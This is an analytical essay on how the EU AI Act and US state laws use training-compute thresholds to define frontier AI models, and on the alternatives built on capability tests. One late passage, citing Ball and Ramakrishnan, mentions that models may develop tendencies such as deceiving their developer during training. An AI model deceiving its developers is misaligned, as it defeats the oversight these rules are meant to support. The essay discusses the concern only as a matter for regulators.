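The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. A recital in the AI Act explains this as computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Joint Research Centre study proposes a narrower test that would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to the model's current state.

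The second part of that test can greatly change the total. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. The study counts both, because the games depended on how well the program played at the time. Leaving the games out of the count would make the total more than 500 times smaller.

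The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) start from the broader rule that providers should count all compute contributing to a model's capabilities. The Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces the AI Act, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission also uses compute to decide which models count as general-purpose and are therefore subject to the Act's lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The indicator is more than 10^23 training operations, plus the ability to generate text or speech, or to make images or video from text. It can be wrong in either direction. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. For this lower category, the Commission counts only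 compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so one model can have a different official total for each category.

For mixture-of-experts models, the study counts only active parameters, and the Commission's guidelines imply the same approach. The guidelines give the six-times formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is active, but their general method is to count the operations performed in training. Counting all parameters would raise V3 to 6.0×10^25, above the EU threshold, and V4-Pro to 3.2×10^26, above both the EU and American thresholds.

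The study and the European Commission disagree about synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. The study leaves out the compute used to generate the data if other developers could reuse it, partly so that a company that makes its own data is treated the same as one that buys it. The Commission counts this compute unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. A developer can therefore reduce its total by publishing the data, without changing the model.

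Both leave out failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the harder case of a training run that fails midway and restarts from an earlier saved copy. DeepSeek didn't need to do this with V3, but it rolled back V4's training because of instabilities. The lost work never reached the final parameters, so the study's test would exclude it. The guidelines don't mention restarts. A count based on chip-hours would normally include the lost work, while one based on the size of the training set would not.

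The Commission lets developers who distill a model, by training it to imitate "parent" models, leave out the compute used to train the parents. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. The company could argue that it need not count the specialists' training. A developer that gave one model all that training directly would have to count it, even though the final model gains the skills either way.

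For merged models, the guidelines count the compute used to produce all the weights a developer combines. The study's method is similar for most mergers, counting any shared starting model once. But for a mixture of experts built from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 operations, the study's method counts only the largest, for a total of 10^25, while the guidelines appear to give 10^26. The study acknowledges that its method could let a developer hide compute, but reports no evidence of this.

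V4-Pro is so close to the EU threshold that one of these choices could determine whether it crosses it. The table starts with the formula's result of 9.7×10^24 and adds one hypothetical item at a time.

| Hypothetical addition | New total | Joint Research Centre study | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the final model, equal to a tenth of the total | 1.08×10^25 | Optional, if all minor items stay under 20% | Count |
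| Two trillion tokens repeated after restarts | 1.03×10^25 | Leave out | Unclear |
| Five trillion tokens of unpublished synthetic text from a model of the same size | 1.02×10^25 | Leave out, if reusable | Count |
| Experts from a second model trained with 2×10^24 operations | 1.17×10^25 | Leave out | Count |

Even the choice of average can determine whether a compute estimate exceeds 10^25. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean of the parameter and hardware estimates, while its annex recommends the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8.5×10^24 and 1.19×10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

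New kinds of arithmetic could have a much larger effect. The study and the guidelines both count every operation equally, however many bits it uses. But the study also suggests that the six in the formula could fall to 0.16 with BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. It derives this figure from the energy saved, not from a count of operations. For a model of V4-Pro's size, the change would reduce the count from 9.7×10^24 to 2.6×10^23.

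### When someone else modifies the model

Companies often fine-tune a model that another company trained. The European Commission treats the second company as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise. Further training by the original developer adds to the running total.

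California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning but, unlike SB 1047, sets no minimum for it. Suppose one company trains a model using compute equal to 97% of the relevant threshold, and another fine-tunes it using a further 10% of the threshold. In California the total is 107%, so the second company has probably trained a frontier model. In the EU, the second company does not become a provider because it used only about a tenth of the original compute, and the first company stayed below the threshold. Apparently neither would have the duties for systemic risk, unless the model qualified through its capabilities or the Commission designated it.

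### Models that keep learning or design other models

Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how regulators should count training compute if models learn continuously after release. Suppose a model with 49 billion active parameters handles a trillion tokens a day for its users. Running it takes about 9.8×10^22 operations a day. If all of these counted as training, the model would add 10^25 operations to its training total in 102 days, however little it learned. If only the operations used for learning counted, and the model learned from one token in a hundred, adding that many would take more than nine years.

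EU rules don't clearly settle which approach applies. The recital refers to computation before deployment, but the guidelines treat a provider's later development as part of the same model and expect the provider to monitor compute throughout the model's life.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design using less compute than the threshold. They ask whether the new model should inherit the old one's status, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. The study's test would exclude the old model's compute, because it neither updated the new model's parameters nor depended on their state. The guidelines are less clear, because they exclude research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and here an AI system learned some of the lessons.

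### Who can check the figure

Outsiders can check part of the calculation for an open-weight model. The published files show how many parameters it has and how many are active, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. For a closed model, outsiders usually have none of these numbers.

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. The guidelines tell providers to estimate compute before the main training run and, if the estimate triggers notification, to report it to two significant figures. Providers may choose their own method, provided they believe it is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly estimates 7.8×10^24 may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25 without notifying the Commission.

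A regulator could ask for estimates by both methods and compare them. DeepSeek's figures for V3 pass this check. Zhao and colleagues report a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and about 2.67 million chip-hours, which is very close to the published figure. But all these numbers come from DeepSeek, and a company that wanted to mislead a regulator could submit false numbers that match. The Joint Research Centre study acknowledges that the check cannot detect fraud. It suggests treating estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That tolerance is as large as the gap between the EU and American thresholds.

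Cloud companies have better evidence because they know how many chips each customer used and for how long. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can split its work between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The cluster that trained V3 had about a fiftieth of that capacity, but at the utilisation DeepSeek achieved, it could have passed the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about five months. A register with that cut-off would therefore help to enforce the American threshold more than the European one.

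The study also suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would cast suspicion on developers who find better algorithms, including DeepSeek, which reports that its V3 model is comparable to leading closed models. Employees who know the real figure may be a more reliable source, and the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to them. Chips that log their own activity could eventually provide stronger evidence, but the technology was not available when the study appeared.

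### Counting rules as accounting standards

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that accountants face the same kind of problem in deciding when a sale becomes revenue and whether development spending is an immediate cost or an investment. American and international standards still differ on the second question, but investors use both. On this view, regulators need only choose reasonable counting rules, publish them and revise them when necessary.

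Ball and Ramakrishnan object that each of their questions has many possible answers, and that states with the same statutory wording may choose different ones. The European Commission has shown that a regulator can settle many of these questions in a few pages. Most models, such as V3, are also far below any threshold, so the disputed items won't affect their status. The comparison with accounting is therefore a good answer to the charge that compute is too vague to measure.

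The comparison with financial accounting is weaker for models near a regulatory threshold. If an accounting rule changes a company's profit by 3%, investors see a slightly different profit, but a 3% change in V4-Pro's compute could determine whether a set of duties applies at all. Counting rules will also need frequent revision. The Joint Research Centre study says its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before models trained specifically to reason became common.

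Accounting standards also depend on auditors who can inspect a company's books. Illinois's audit requirement covers only large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly calculates its model's training compute as below 10^26 operations would conclude that it doesn't need an auditor, and nobody would check the calculation.

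## How changes in AI methods weaken compute thresholds

An agreed way of counting operations is useful only if the count indicates what a model can do. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds assume that more training compute means more capability. The evidence for this comes mainly from scaling laws, statistical relationships between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly enough with added compute that developers can forecast it. The Joint Research Centre study plots 231 language models, and the larger training runs clearly reached lower losses.

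Legislators care about harm, which is only indirectly related to loss. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, says that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, and the harm a capability causes depends partly on how well society can defend itself. The Joint Research Centre study, which Heim co-wrote, adds that compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one of them. This makes compute less suited to laws about a few particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

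Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, tested how closely benchmark scores track training compute by estimating the compute of several language models from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the estimate was 1.5×10^25 operations, above the EU threshold, and the true figure was 7.9×10^24, below it. An error of that size matters little if a law only has to separate models trained with 10^23 operations from those trained with 10^26. But Epoch AI left out reasoning models and used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Its result therefore applies to models built in similar ways at about the same time, while a statutory threshold has to work for years and across many methods.

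### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding better architectures, training methods and data, so a given capability takes less compute each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations will need only 10^25 after this long:

years = log 10 ÷ log *r*

If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls threefold a year, a common assumption, it falls tenfold in 2.1 years. Some published estimates are close to that annual rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates a 2024 finding that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measured the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score,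 which fell five- to tenfold a year. After restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimated that better algorithms accounted for a gain of about threefold a year.

Other estimates are much further apart. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found an annual gain of only 1.6-fold for a fixed dataset and model size. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is tenfold. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looked at models that reached a given score with less compute than any model before them. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.)

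| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Time for a 10^26 capability to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| 2024 finding restated in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7× (95% interval 1.8–6.3×) | 2.3 years (1.2–4.0 years) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
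| MIRI | 60× | 7 months |

A legal threshold calls for the broader estimates. A regulator worried about a small model that can write malware has no reason to care whether its developer used a cleverer algorithm or cleaner data, so an estimate that holds the data fixed is too low for this purpose. Ho's guess covers data and post-training as well, but he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Some studies fit a line through a handful of models, which has produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. A tenfold annual rate would also make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. One year is a reasonable central guess for how long the next tenfold fall in required compute will take, but the evidence is too weak to extrapolate that rate over a decade.

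The US threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, matching what 10^26 operations could achieve then would take about 3×10^24 by December 2026, roughly the amount DeepSeek used for V3. With a tenfold annual fall, it would take less than 10^23.

Small developers may benefit less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with older networks called LSTMs. Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. The paper attributes 88% of its estimated gains, measured logarithmically, to this switch and to a later change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales, so a company training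 with 10^24 operations would gain less from them than a leading laboratory. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolated to 10^23. Ho also observes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

Leading developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models, according to the Joint Research Centre study, so their models have generally stayed above the thresholds. The companies whose models fall below are followers reproducing abilities that were new a year or two earlier. Whether this counts as under-inclusion depends on what a legislature means by "frontier". A law about the newest and least understood models can ignore the followers, but a law about a level of danger cannot, because their models are as dangerous as the originals unless defences have improved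 in the meantime.

Legislators could try to correct for efficiency by using "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. For a model trained two years after the base year, the multiplier is 2.6 at the lowest rate of efficiency gain in the table and 3,600 at the highest, so a run of 10^25 operations could count as anywhere from 2.6×10^25 to 3.6×10^28.

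Regulators could instead keep lowering the threshold, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, compute would no longer be useful to regulators.

### Reasoning models and inference compute

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known "reasoning" model. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, often ones with answers a computer can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Reinforcement learning requires extra training compute after pre-training, and writing out the reasoning requires extra inference compute every time someone uses the model.

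The laws do count the extra training, which used to be too small to matter. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute in most cases, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They recommended counting only pre-training. Post-training then took up about 20% of DeepSeek's compute budget for its reasoning model, R1. The Joint Research Centre study says its authors would not have expected this a year earlier.

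The extra training can also improve a model by more than its compute would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model trained with just over 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. Epoch AI's running list of its research, *AI software progress*, includes an August 2025 analysis finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Another analysis, from September 2025, explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

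Inference compute is a bigger problem for the thresholds, because none of them counts the operations a model performs when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls the laws "silent on inference". A user can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many attempts and keeping the best. The second method works particularly well when attempts are easy to check, as they are for someone trying to break into a server. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. Ansari did not measure these figures and offers them as an illustration.

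Adding inference compute to the training total would not fix the threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, performs about 10^11 operations per token. If it reasons for a million tokens about one problem, that takes about 10^17 operations, a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold. A user can therefore make a model much more capable on a hard problem with an amount of compute that is negligible compared with its training total. If regulators instead added up the inference for all users, the total would mostly reflect the model's popularity.

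This kind of capability is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* reports that the amount of inference a fixed budget buys at a given level of performance grows five- to tenfold each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Users can therefore afford more and more reasoning from a model whose training compute stays the same.

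Reasoning models also make compute thresholds harder to enforce. The Joint Research Centre study suggested investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but a model may do so because it reasons at length. For this reason, Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their scores.

### Distilled and reused models

A developer can train a model with much less compute by building on an existing one, for instance by distilling it. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute. At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 3×10^24, below both the American and EU thresholds. BERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for larger models, but even a much higher one would keep the distilled model below the American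 threshold.

Small models can also gain particular skills from synthetic training data with very little additional compute. The Joint Research Centre study describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after further training with about 2% of its original compute. Strong results on the test, around 80%, had previously required about 34 billion parameters. The study adds that small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across different subjects. That limits them as general assistants, but a small model that is good at finding software flaws could still be dangerous.

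Distillation is one of several shortcuts. Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to build a frontier-level model below a compute threshold. A developer can rely on inference, fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse components of existing models, or expand a model that someone has already trained. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. That is true if the developer's methods stay the same, but these shortcuts change them. The Commission's counting rules also make it easier for a distilled model to stay below a threshold, because they leave out the compute that went into its parent models.

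Market comparisons give a rough idea of how far companies can get with little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January. Distillation, talented staff and published research may each explain part of this, but these comparisons cannot separate their effects.

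Compute thresholds still have some value because a distilled model needs a parent model. If a law covers the parent, regulators can learn from its developer which abilities smaller models may soon have. But they may get only a few months' notice, and the developer's legal duties do not pass to whoever distills the model.

Reuse can also cause over-inclusion. According to the Joint Research Centre study, when a developer merges two separately trained models, their compute may add up without a proportional increase in capabilities. If a developer merged two mediocre models trained with 6×10^24 operations each, and regulators added the figures, the merged model would cross the EU threshold but might still be mediocre.

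### Systems of models, and learning after release

Capability can also come from scaffolding, the software and tools around a model. In a system for attacking software, for example, one model might read the target's code, a second might write an attack, and an ordinary program might run the attack and return the error messages so that the models can try again. If each model took 2×10^25 operations to train, neither would reach the American threshold. An engineer could make the system far more effective by rewriting the program, without any further training.

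Ansari argues that in such systems the capability lies in the scaffolding as much as in the model. He does not measure how much the scaffolding adds, and the gap in coverage is narrower than his argument suggests. Many of the strongest agents presumably use the strongest models, which the thresholds may already cover. The gap is limited to systems that reach a dangerous level using only small models. Developers may also build some of the scaffolding's capability into the models through training. In August 2025, an analysis listed by Epoch AI predicted that developers would train agents to work together instead of relying on elaborate prompts. This training would add to the models' compute totals, though perhaps not much to each model's.

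Learning after deployment also makes compute thresholds less reliable. A system can learn by updating its model's parameters, which takes training operations that a regulator could at least try to count. It can also save notes, successful solutions or pieces of code and consult them later. This requires no training, so the compute total stays the same however much the system learns. Two customers could start with the same model and a year later have systems with quite different abilities.

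The threshold also assumes that training ends at some point, when someone can evaluate the model. The Joint Research Centre study warns that with continuous training there may be no distinct "training run", and notes that OpenAI already updates its models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. If regulators counted no operations after release, a model could improve indefinitely without crossing the threshold. The study gives no measurements of how much models improve by learning in use, so the size of this problem is harder to judge than the effect of more efficient training.

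### Specialised biology models

Biology models trained on proteins or DNA were below the general thresholds from the start. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it found no publicly disclosed biology models. The thresholds therefore miss these models even without efficiency gains, and more efficient training would put them further below.

Executive Order 14110 dealt with this through a separate biological threshold of 10^23 operations, but the states did not copy it. Lowering their general threshold to that figure would be a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025, and presumably few of them could help anyone make a pathogen. A separate biological threshold avoids covering the models that could not. To set one, drafters need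 evidence about how compute relates to danger in biology, but the scaling evidence behind the general thresholds comes from language models.

Heim and Koessler say that rules outside general-purpose AI regulation partly address the risks from low-compute models. That answer is fair if such rules exist. California's law, for example, counts a model as a foundation model only if it is designed for general output, so the law would not cover a pure biology model even if its developer used 10^27 operations.

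### More models above the thresholds

Some capable models stay below the thresholds, but many others are exceeding them as training budgets grow. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, training compute increases tenfold every 17 months.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. The list includes GPT-4, released in 2023, which took about 2.1×10^25 operations to train. The first model Epoch AI placed above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated trends in spending, hardware and the number of models to project about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For 2030 it projected 235,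 with 61 and 528 in the same two scenarios.

These forecasts depend heavily on investment. In the median scenario, a single developer uses a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030, while in the conservative one spending levels off at $30 billion. The forecasts also cover only "notable" models, such as widely used or record-setting ones, and count all versions built on one pre-trained model as a single model. They would therefore understate the work of a regulator who had to deal with every version.

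Crossing the EU threshold of 10^25 operations is becoming routine for a large company. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (December 2025), Lee calculated that one site could train more than 20 models of GPT-4's size each month. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Smaller companies can increasingly afford to cross the threshold as well. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, using an optimistic assumption about rental costs. They also cited a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would lower the price to roughly $3.5 million in 2026.

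Critics such as David Sacks describe this growth as over-inclusion, and they are right relative to the frontier. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, 50 times the EU threshold of 10^25. But a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, because methods have improved. If the threshold was low enough to cover dangerous models in 2023, the new models above it are at least as capable as those the drafters had in mind. Covering them is over-inclusive only if the original models turned out to be harmless or society has since learned to cope with such abilities.

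Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. They see evidence that the covered models pose little risk as a reason to raise it, along with the growing burden on smaller companies and the regulator. Legislators who want to follow this advice must decide which consideration matters more, and amending the threshold would also take time.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who offer the best-developed defence of compute thresholds, accept most of these criticisms and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They were responding partly to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that the thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They replied that she had overlooked what the thresholds are for. In their view, regulators should use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look,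 and should use what they find to decide what safeguards a model needs.

In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold notifies the regulator, evaluates the model's capabilities and assesses its risks. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can begin at once, but the developer should be able to drop any that prove unnecessary. They think compute should trigger only fairly light duties because it is a crude measure, and that most AI rules should not depend on it at all. Discrimination in hiring, for instance, depends on how an employer uses a model, and privacy violations can involve models of any size.

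Regulators in other fields also use thresholds as filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. Regulators can use the number of users to decide which platforms to examine, even though it does not show that a platform is harmful. They can use a compute threshold in the same way to decide which AI projects to examine before there is a model to test.

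This defence handles over-inclusion better than under-inclusion. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer pays for a notification and an evaluation, and may then have no further obligations. But a model that falls below the filter is never examined more closely. An environmental regulator can set its initial level low enough to catch nearly everything that matters, because the toxicity of a given concentration of a chemical doesn't change from year to year. A fixed compute threshold will miss more dangerous models each year, as distillation, inference and cheaper training bring dangerous abilities within reach of smaller models.

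This matters less where regulators have another way to bring a model under the law. The Joint Research Centre study says the EU threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate models below it. The first-filter argument is therefore fairly strong in the EU, provided the Commission notices the right models. It is weaker in California, New York and Illinois, where a developer below 10^26 operations has no duties under the frontier laws, even if everyone agrees its model is dangerous.

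Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in the same year. Reasoning models changed the link faster than Heim and Koessler had expected, though they did not break it.

### Aiming at the leading models

The Joint Research Centre study proposed using the compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day, and no longer to track a fixed level of capability. To do so, it recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year.

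Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold at the start of 2027, too many for a regulator that can examine only 20. Even in the conservative scenario, there would be 61 by 2030. These totals are high partly because they include models that newer ones have overtaken. The regulator would have to remove old models from the category or raise the threshold again.

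The study also suggests a relative threshold, which would rise automatically. It could be set at one tenth of the largest known training run, or follow the general trend in frontier compute so that no single company's run would move it too far. Epoch AI forecasts that 11 models would pass the one-tenth test in 2030 in its median scenario, 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. These are annual figures, whereas the 235 models above 10^26 would have accumulated over several years, but the relative threshold would still keep the workload much closer to the study's target.

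Both proposals assume that the leading models are among those trained with the most compute. The evidence from 2025 was mixed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4×10^25 operations, and GPT-5 used less compute. If that estimate was right, GPT-5 fell below the American threshold, and California's definition would not have covered OpenAI's flagship model. That estimate may well have been too low, since elsewhere on the same list Epoch AI grouped GPT-4.5 with the much larger Grok-3.

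Public data for 2026 are less complete. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of general capability with a score of 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch AI's largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model that was not among the three leaders. However, leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so undisclosed runs may be much larger. Epoch AI had predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably reverse GPT-5's reduction in compute. If today's leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, as EconoTimes reported, they are all well above 10^26.

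Compute therefore seems good enough to place a model in the leading group but poor at ranking models within it. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations only has to identify the group. A relative threshold depends more on the ranking, because it is calculated from the largest run. One tenth of Grok 4's total is 5×10^25 operations, close to the low estimate for GPT-4.5, so one company's very large but unremarkable model could have pushed a better rival out of the category. If another company had secretly used 10^27 operations, the threshold should have been 10^26, and regulators would not have known. Basing the threshold on the trend in known runs would reduce the effect of one unusually large run, but it would still leave out secret ones.

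A relative threshold also fails to cover small models with dangerous abilities. If frontier compute grows fivefold each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds, a capability that first appears at the threshold will need 1/15 of the threshold compute a year later and 1/225 after two years.

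## Defining the category by capability or by company

If training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, legislators can try to measure capability directly. The EU AI Act already does this in principle by classifying a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but it doesn't name the tests to use. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre published a possible method in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, six reports that the European Commission says helped inform its guidelines for providers.

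### Testing for general ability

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks into one overall measure, or at most a few. This is possible because scores tend to rise together, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding too. They would use principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. Researchers can then compare this measure with the training compute of existing models to get an "observational scaling law" without the expense of training a new series of models.

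Under such a trigger, a developer would run the benchmarks on its finished model and compare its scores with the leaders', and an outside laboratory could repeat the tests. A company with a small but very capable model would finally have a definite way to tell whether the EU's definition covers it.

The method is less suited to finding a particular danger. Principal components analysis captures what the benchmarks have in common and gives little weight to a skill that varies independently of the rest. If a model is ordinary in most subjects but unusually good at designing toxins, its overall score will still be ordinary. In another of the six reports, on safety benchmarks, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend costly safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk domains. That would cover a model sold for toxicology, but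 probably not an average chatbot with the same skill.

A threshold set relative to the best model also covers too many models once scores approach the benchmark's maximum. Suppose a regulator covers every model within five points of the best on a 100-point scale. In the first year the best model scores 70 and an ordinary commercial model scores 50, so the ordinary one is not covered. Two years later their successors score 98 and 95, because few of the benchmark's questions are still hard for either. The ordinary model is now covered, although it may be as far behind as ever. A fixed pass mark well below 100 would still work, but more models would reach it every year, which is also the complaint about fixed compute thresholds.

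### Testing for dangerous abilities

An alternative is to test only for the abilities that worry legislators. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. The agency would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. Models with the same dangerous abilities would then have the same legal status, however much compute their developers used.

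This fits the purpose of the American laws better than a measure of general ability does, but it leaves most of the work to the agency, which would need separate tests for biology, hacking and loss of control, and a pass mark for each. The agency would also have to decide how much of the tests to publish. Developers need to know the tests to predict whether the law will cover them, but they can train a model to do well or badly on tests they have seen.

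The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislatures, describes dangerous capabilities but sets no tests for them. A model is a "frontier AI model" if it can perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and could cause serious harm if it ran without meaningful human control. Serious harm includes death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill excludes models that a developer designs and deploys for a single, well-defined task.

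Read literally, this definition covers far more than frontier models. A cheap companion chatbot could cause severe psychological harm to a vulnerable user, and it can handle both language and some planning. That breadth would be hard to defend in a licensing law. It matters less here because the bill mainly makes developers liable as manufacturers when a defective model hurts someone, so the developer of a harmless model would rarely pay anything. The developer would still have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and guess beforehand whether a court would consider its model a frontier model.

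The bill also counts anyone who has used more than 10^26 operations in a training run as a "frontier AI developer", with the figure in square brackets for each state to reconsider. This criterion adds little, because the liability and record-keeping provisions apply to harm from frontier AI models. A company that crossed the threshold without producing such a model would have almost no duties under the bill.

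### Late results, better tools and reasons not to look

Capability tests need a finished or at least partly trained model. Testing at that stage is early enough to control the model's release, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, but too late for precautions during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the developer, would probably arise during training, when they are hardest to establish. Someone could also steal a model's weights before anyone runs the test that would require the developer to guard them.

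The result also depends on how testers set up the model. Suppose the law covers any model that can exploit half of a set of software flaws. A model might manage 10% in a single attempt without tools, and 60% with a code interpreter and an hour to work. If testers use the simpler set-up, the law will miss models that become dangerous in ordinary use. If they look for the best set-up, testing becomes expensive, and the result can change when somebody writes better software. The differences may be very large. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a claim by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that letting models reason was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. They also note that dozens or hundreds of small models can work in parallel, and testers who examined each model alone would learn little about what they can do together.

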